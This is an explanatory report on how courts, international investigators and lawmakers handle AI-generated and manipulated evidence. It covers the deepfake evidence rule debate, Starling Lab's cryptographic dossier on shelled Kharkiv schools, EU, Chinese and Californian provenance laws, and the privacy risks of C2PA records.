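Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge who helped draft an early proposal for Rule 901(c), disagrees that the old rules are enough. In Law360's 2024 report *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, he accepted that fake evidence has always existed, but said there was "never fake evidence that so many people could produce so convincingly".

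The survey cannot settle this disagreement because it counted challenges, so it missed any fakes that nobody noticed. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, and a grand jury indicted someone for an event that never happened. The government later had the case dismissed, and a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the material. Still, the case exposes a gap in Pfefferkorn's point about lawyers' duties, since those duties do not stop lawyers from presenting a fake they believe is real. The survey also left out state courts, where family cases are, according to a Virginia judge, a hotbed of fabricated images.

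The committee returned to the subject in Boston on 15 October. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told it that she did not expect there ever to be a scientific method for detecting AI images. Brinsa notes that Anderson also works on provenance standards, which would become more important if she is right. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. The committee's last known decision on deepfakes is therefore still the one it made in May.

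Pfefferkorn is more concerned that, under the current rules, provenance technology could "exacerbate existing disparities in who gets believed" if some people have $9,000 cameras that sign their pictures and others have ordinary phones. Lawyers could encourage jurors to distrust any picture without a signature, and jurors might then fall back on their prejudices about the person who took it. This would happen when the jury weighs the evidence, so a low bar for admission would not prevent it.

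The price has fallen since her talk in June, because the iPhone 18 Pro now signs photographs. But a new top-end phone is still expensive, and people cannot choose which phone they have when they witness a crime. The draft rule could make the disparity worse. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, has suggested a list of facts that could support a claim of fabrication, including missing metadata and the absence of the original file. A witness with only a copy from a messaging app could easily have both problems.

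### The shelled schools of Kharkiv

Starling Lab first took its method into international law after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It worked with Hala Systems, a company that develops technology to protect civilians, and with the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. They called the work Project Dokaz, from the Ukrainian word for proof. Simon, in *New Evidence Techniques Document Bombed Ukrainian Schools For ICC*, describes how they built the case:

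1. Michael Sheldon, a researcher at the think tank's lab, collected Telegram posts about the Russian advance on Kharkiv between 2 and 16 March 2022. The monitors narrowed these to 144 posts that contained artillery fire and whose location they could establish with some certainty.
2. Hala's lawyers chose to concentrate on schools, which are protected under the law of war unless they become military objectives. The final dossier covered attacks on five of them.
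3. The team saved the posts as web archives, which are working copies of web pages, and signed them with the certificates that secure Starling's and Hala's own websites.
4. It registered hashes of the material on public ledgers and stored encrypted copies on Filecoin and Storj.
5. Investigators compared the posts with satellite images and other public information.

Simon names two ledgers, Avalanche and LikeCoin. The original announcement, USC Shoah Foundation's *Starling Lab and Hala Systems file Cryptographic Submission of Evidence*, lists seven. It also names Avalanche, Hedera and the company behind a third ledger, Flow, as new industry partners of the project. These partnerships may explain the long list better than any need for seven records.

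The group sent its 100-page dossier to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) on 10 June 2022. In January 2023 it added photographs and videos that local people had taken of two of the damaged schools. They used Android phones with ProofMode, an app that records metadata and has third parties register each file's hash and time. The lab wanted a court to be able to attribute the pictures even if the photographers could not testify. Authenticated capture therefore does not require a $9,000 camera, although an app offers a weaker root of trust than a signing sensor.

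In the announcement, Jonathan Dotan justified the method by saying that cyberwar had "weaponized doubt to undermine trust in digital evidence". He told CNN that the aim was to add "layers of trust". Horowitz reports in *A crypto-based dossier could help prove Russia committed war crimes* that Dotan was thinking of a trial ten years later, when people would have forgotten the attack and someone would need to prove what had happened to each piece of evidence.

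The method suits that purpose because posts disappear and war crimes cases can take decades. But the team could seal the Telegram posts only when it archived them, so the seal cannot show whether an author had altered a picture before uploading it. The field photographs were protected from the moment they were taken, but they showed damage after the attacks, not who had caused it.

Some of the most important disputes were not about authenticity. A pro-Russian Telegram group claimed soldiers from Ukraine's Azov Battalion had been in School 17, which could have made the school a lawful target. The investigators had to answer this claim with other evidence. Kelly Matheson, a human rights lawyer, told CNN that the lab's methods were extremely useful, but that prosecutors would still need more evidence about the perpetrators and their intent.

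No court is known to have relied on the dossier. The group sent it to the prosecutor under Article 15 of the court's statute, which allows outside organisations to supply information. It did not go before a judge, although the announcement called it a first for "any court submission in the world". Simon reports that the team later briefed investigators and that the prosecutor's office was unfamiliar with the techniques. A timeline in Starling Lab's *Project Dokaz*, which runs to January 2026, lists both submissions and several citations of the lab's work by United Nations bodies, but no use of the material in an ICC case.

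Simon also concedes that the cryptographic records were "not strictly necessary" under the ICC's permissive rules. Quick explains in *Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC* that the court has no formal authentication requirement. Judges consider whether an item is relevant, how much it helps to prove and whether it would unfairly prejudice the trial. Quick wants the court to give more weight to files with hashes and full custody records, while still admitting a phone video that has neither. That would favor evidence like the lab's without excluding evidence from victims who lack the tools, but the victims' evidence could still count for less, as Pfefferkorn fears.

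### Guidance for evidence affected by AI

After a meeting of legal experts and technologists in The Hague in July 2025, Simon published interim guidance for investigators and courts with Rewald and two other co-authors from the Fénix Foundation, which works on technology and international justice. *When Tech Disrupts Faster Than Rules Adapt* uses "AI-affected evidence" to cover three kinds of material: AI-generated material, genuine material altered with AI, and material that investigators found with AI tools. It sets out four principles based on existing practice.

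Auditability means keeping a record of how investigators collected, processed and stored each item. If an AI tool picks out one video from thousands, nobody may be able to explain exactly why. Under a proposed "explainable-enough" standard, investigators would record the tools they used so that others could repeat the work as closely as possible.

Corroboration means checking an item against independent sources. A convincing account history used to be a reason to trust a social media post, but AI can now invent a person with years of consistent posts. The paper also warns against demanding so much corroboration that investigators leave good evidence unused, which would give liars an advantage before the case reached court.

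Prejudice is the risk that a vivid image will influence judges even after they learn that it is fake. One remedy is to have technical experts examine a video's provenance before the judges watch it. Another risk is a "Reverse CSI Effect", in which judges defer too readily to evidence because it looks technically sophisticated. Pfefferkorn uses the same phrase for the opposite risk, that jurors will distrust evidence because it lacks that sophistication. Both could occur in one trial if one side had signed photographs and the other did not.

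The remaining principle is provenance. International judges prefer to hear from an item's creator in person, but the creator of an online video is often unknown. The authors suggest that C2PA records could help, but concede that courts have not yet adequately tested whether such cryptographic evidence is admissible. There is at least one precedent for authenticated capture, an app called eyeWitness to Atrocities that records metadata at capture and maintains the chain of custody. Vazquez Llorente wrote in 2024 that it was the only ready-made tool of its kind to have passed a test in court. She had helped set up the organisation behind the app and worked on that first case.

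## Provenance in law and technical standards

Anyone with the right app can already sign a photograph without new legislation. But Starling Lab's approach can reach the wider public only if camera and phone makers build signing into ordinary devices, and if platforms keep the signed records and show them to viewers. Most of the new laws on synthetic media instead require AI developers to mark what their models produce, which leaves genuine photographs unmarked.

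The table shows what the main laws require of each group, as of December 2026.

| Law | AI developers | Platforms | Camera and phone makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Mark AI output (new systems since 2 August 2026, older ones since 2 December 2026) | No general duty to keep or show marks | No duty |
| China's labelling measures | Label AI output, visibly and in metadata (since 1 September 2025) | Check files for AI labels | No duty |
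| California AI Transparency Act | Mark AI output (since 2 August 2026) | Keep and show provenance data (from 1 January 2027) | Offer provenance data on new devices (from 1 January 2028) |

### Europe and China

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated or manipulated. Under Article 50(4), people and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose this to viewers.

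Providers of systems that were already on the market in August had until 2 December to start marking content (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Nobody has to mark content that entered circulation before August (COBALT, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so many unmarked AI images will remain online.

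The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Signatories normally add signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark to images, audio and video, because the drafters found that no single technique was good enough.

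Signatories must also offer a tool that reads their marks, free of charge in most cases. On request, the tool must supply a signed result containing a hash of the file and a timestamp, which would let an editor or lawyer show later which file it had examined. The drafters did not consider detectors that work without a mark mature enough to satisfy the law.

When a user feeds a file into an AI system, the code commits signatories to making their best efforts to retain any metadata markings that open standards make recognisable. An AI editing tool that did this might preserve a camera's record of a real photograph. But the code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata, and that passage covers AI content, not camera photographs. According to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026), an analysis of the draft guidelines on Article 50, platforms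 that merely host other people's content generally fall outside the article's disclosure duties. A platform that strips the Content Credentials from a news photograph therefore does not break Article 50. Very large platforms have separate obligations under the Digital Services Act.

According to Starling Lab's list of legislation, *Data Integrity in the AI Era* (2026), China's measures require AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry both visible labels and metadata labels that software can read. Platforms must check files for the metadata labels. As in Europe, the aim is to identify AI output. The measures don't give photographers a way to prove that a picture is real.

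### California's separate deadlines

Of the laws in the table, only California's AI Transparency Act covers the records that cameras attach to photographs. The act began in 2024 as SB 942, and *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) extended it to platforms and devices, with a separate start date for each.

California's act applied first to developers, from 2 August 2026. They must put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio and make it as hard to remove as is technically feasible. The original act covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. A further amendment, SB 1000, removed that threshold on 30 September 2026 with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). SB 1000 also rewrote rules on detection and provenance, so companies need to read it together with the later duties in AB 853.

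Large platforms must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users. These companies must check content for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, show users whether the data indicates that the content came from an AI system or a camera, and let users inspect the data. They may not knowingly remove provenance data or digital signatures if it is technically feasible to keep them.

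On the same day, websites that offer AI models for download must stop knowingly offering models that do not add the required disclosures. This could reduce the supply of open models without watermarks, although people will still have the copies they downloaded earlier.

AB 853's requirements for camera and phone makers apply only to devices they first produce for sale in California on or after 1 January 2028. Each device must offer to embed the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date. It must embed disclosures by default, but users can switch them off. The act does not expressly require the device to sign this information. A maker that followed C2PA would sign it, but the act alone does not guarantee the authenticated capture that Starling Lab wants.

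Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and every day counts as a new violation. Late amendments removed several requirements for platforms and device makers, according to the California Legislature's Senate analysis, *California AI Transparency Act* (2025).

### What the lab has asked for

Starling Lab's documented influence is on standards. It helped write the C2PA standard, and says it also advised on the first white paper and carried out the standard's first real-world implementation, the Reuters project.

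Adam Rose makes the clearest policy proposals. In the Poynter essay, Rose calls on camera makers, platforms, browsers and operating systems to coordinate, and wants platforms to display provenance as prominently as likes or views. Rose also wants users to be able to withhold data such as a phone's serial number, which could endanger a whistleblower.

California's platform rules resemble this proposal, but AB 853, the bill that created them, became law months before the essay appeared. The Senate analysis lists the California Initiative on Technology and Democracy, not Starling Lab, as the bill's source.

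The lab's own list of legislation takes no side. It gives a single date for California, 2 August 2026, although the duties for platforms and cameras begin later. It also includes two bills that were still pending in May 2026:

- The federal COPIED Act would direct the US standards agency, NIST, to set standards for provenance, watermarks and detection. It would also bar companies from training AI on content that carries provenance information without consent.
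- New York's Stop Deepfakes Act would require AI providers to attach provenance metadata and social platforms to preserve it. State agencies would have to attach it where practicable, which comes closer to the lab's idea of labelling what is real.

### How a record can expose its maker

The main objection comes from WITNESS, an organisation that helped shape C2PA and still considers provenance necessary. WITNESS's *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (2025) describes its part in the coalition's work. In July 2026 it published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which gives seven invented scenarios of how provenance records could harm people. About thirty experts reviewed the work, according to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026).

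Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* describes a scenario in which a documentary filmmaker uses C2PA software because her distributors require it. She entered her name when she installed it, and by default the software adds her account details to every file she exports. The setting to turn this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened. She films a confrontation between managers and workers and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but the file includes her name.

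Removing the name may not be enough to hide the source. In another scenario, a human rights group submits footage from a conflict zone anonymously, but the record still identifies the tool that signed it. The group has published other videos under its own name with the same tool, and few people in the region use it, so a hostile government can work out who sent the footage. If a viewer's software contacts an outside server to check a file, the server may also log the viewer's IP address, the time and the file checked.

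These are scenarios, not documented cases, and Techdirt's headline puts too much of the blame on watermark mandates. The filmmaker's name was in signed metadata, not a watermark, and Article 50 does not require anyone to mark footage that AI has not touched. Her distributors and the software's default settings exposed her. WITNESS's legal warning concerns future laws. A government could deliberately require creators to identify themselves, or a well-meaning regulator could mandate C2PA without understanding what the software discloses. The coalition behind C2PA acknowledges part of this danger in its *Initial Adoption Assessment*, which lists surveillance using combined provenance data among the possible harms.

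California's act partly protects users' privacy. The information that cameras must offer to embed does not include the user's name or location, and platforms do not have to show data that could reasonably be linked to a particular user. But platforms must not strip digital signatures, and the act excludes anything inside a signature from its definition of personal provenance data. If a photographer signs under their own name, a platform generally has to leave the name in place.

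### Opting out, redacting and signing anonymously

Supporters of C2PA reply that nobody has to disclose so much. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* states that its workflows require no sensitive information and lists redaction and anonymous or pseudonymous signing among the available protections.

Making capture optional is the simplest protection, and Apple's signing mode already works this way. But the filmmaker also had an option, which didn't help because she never saw it. The default setting matters more than whether users can change it, which is why WITNESS (2026) told the EU in January that systems should not embed identifying information by default. The final European code comes close to this. It encourages companies to add richer metadata only if they leave out privacy-sensitive details, and to put any such details that a user requests in a separate part of the record.

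Kaye and Dixon (2025), in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, warn that the absence of C2PA data can lower trust in a picture. Rose expects this to happen once provenance becomes the norm, but also wants people to be free to withhold provenance data. These positions conflict for a whistleblower, because withholding the data would be the safest choice but would make the evidence look suspicious.

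A photographer could redact the location and leave the rest of the history in the file. This works only if they know the sensitive detail is there and remove it before the file spreads.

A photographer can instead leave their identity out from the start. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) considers a photographer who is documenting abuses and wants to show an affiliation with an agency such as Reuters. The agency does not want to be able to tell which of its photographers signed a picture, because a government could then force it to give up the name. A shared or anonymous signature would meet both needs, but how much it hides depends on how many people share it. A signature that only a dozen people in a war zone could have produced may almost identify the photographer, whereas one common to millions of phones reveals little.

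None of these measures protects the person who checks a file. The European code gives that person some protection by requiring signatories' online detection services to delete uploaded content immediately and collect only the data they need. The services may still keep traffic logs, which can contain IP addresses, for a limited time for security reasons.

### Who decides which keys to trust

Who vouches for a key also matters more when the signer is anonymous. Anyone can create a key and sign a fake with it, so C2PA bases trust on the identity behind the key, which may be a person, a pseudonym, a service or a device. Software that checks a record has to trace the signer's certificate back to the coalition's official trust list. When Sean Goedecke looked at the list, it contained only 26 certificates, although one certificate can be used to validate many others.

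A short list of trusted certificates makes forgery harder, but it gives a lot of power to whoever decides what goes on the list. Technology and news companies make up most of the coalition, and WITNESS wants human rights oversight to continue after a standard is published. A small developer who cannot get a recognised certificate may produce valid signatures that general-purpose tools still treat as untrusted. Reuters avoided this problem by checking its own cameras' keys.

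Governments could also take control of the signing keys. WITNESS points out that a state could require journalists to register with a national authority before signing their work, without any changes to C2PA.

Golaszewski and colleagues also warn that C2PA may mislead policymakers who rely on it too soon. California's act does not name C2PA, but it refers to "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body, and C2PA is the obvious candidate. A platform could comply with the act by displaying a C2PA record even if someone had replaced the timestamp in a way that checking tools do not detect.

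### Will the different schemes work together?

Unlike signed metadata, watermarks have no open standard that many companies share, so someone with a suspicious image may have to try one company's detector after another. Signatories to the European code have until 2 February 2027 to make this easier. They can adopt a common method for querying each other's detectors, add a public marker to the file that identifies the right detector, build a shared detection service, or find a comparable solution.

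Google may have a head start in watermarking because other AI companies have begun to adopt its watermark, SynthID. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names ElevenLabs as another partner and writes that Google is also working to adopt C2PA. A common watermark would be convenient for users, but if it is SynthID, they will depend on one company's technology. A common watermark also would not help identify content from models that leave no mark. Ibrahim (2026), in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, argues that real images should be authenticated for this reason, though Ibrahim is an executive at Truepic, which sells that service.

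Methods of signing images at capture could also vary by company, since Apple's reference images differ from C2PA. California's ban on stripping provenance data covers only data that complies with a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. Unless Apple's format meets that test, a platform could remove the proof of authenticity from an iPhone photo in 2027 without violating the ban.
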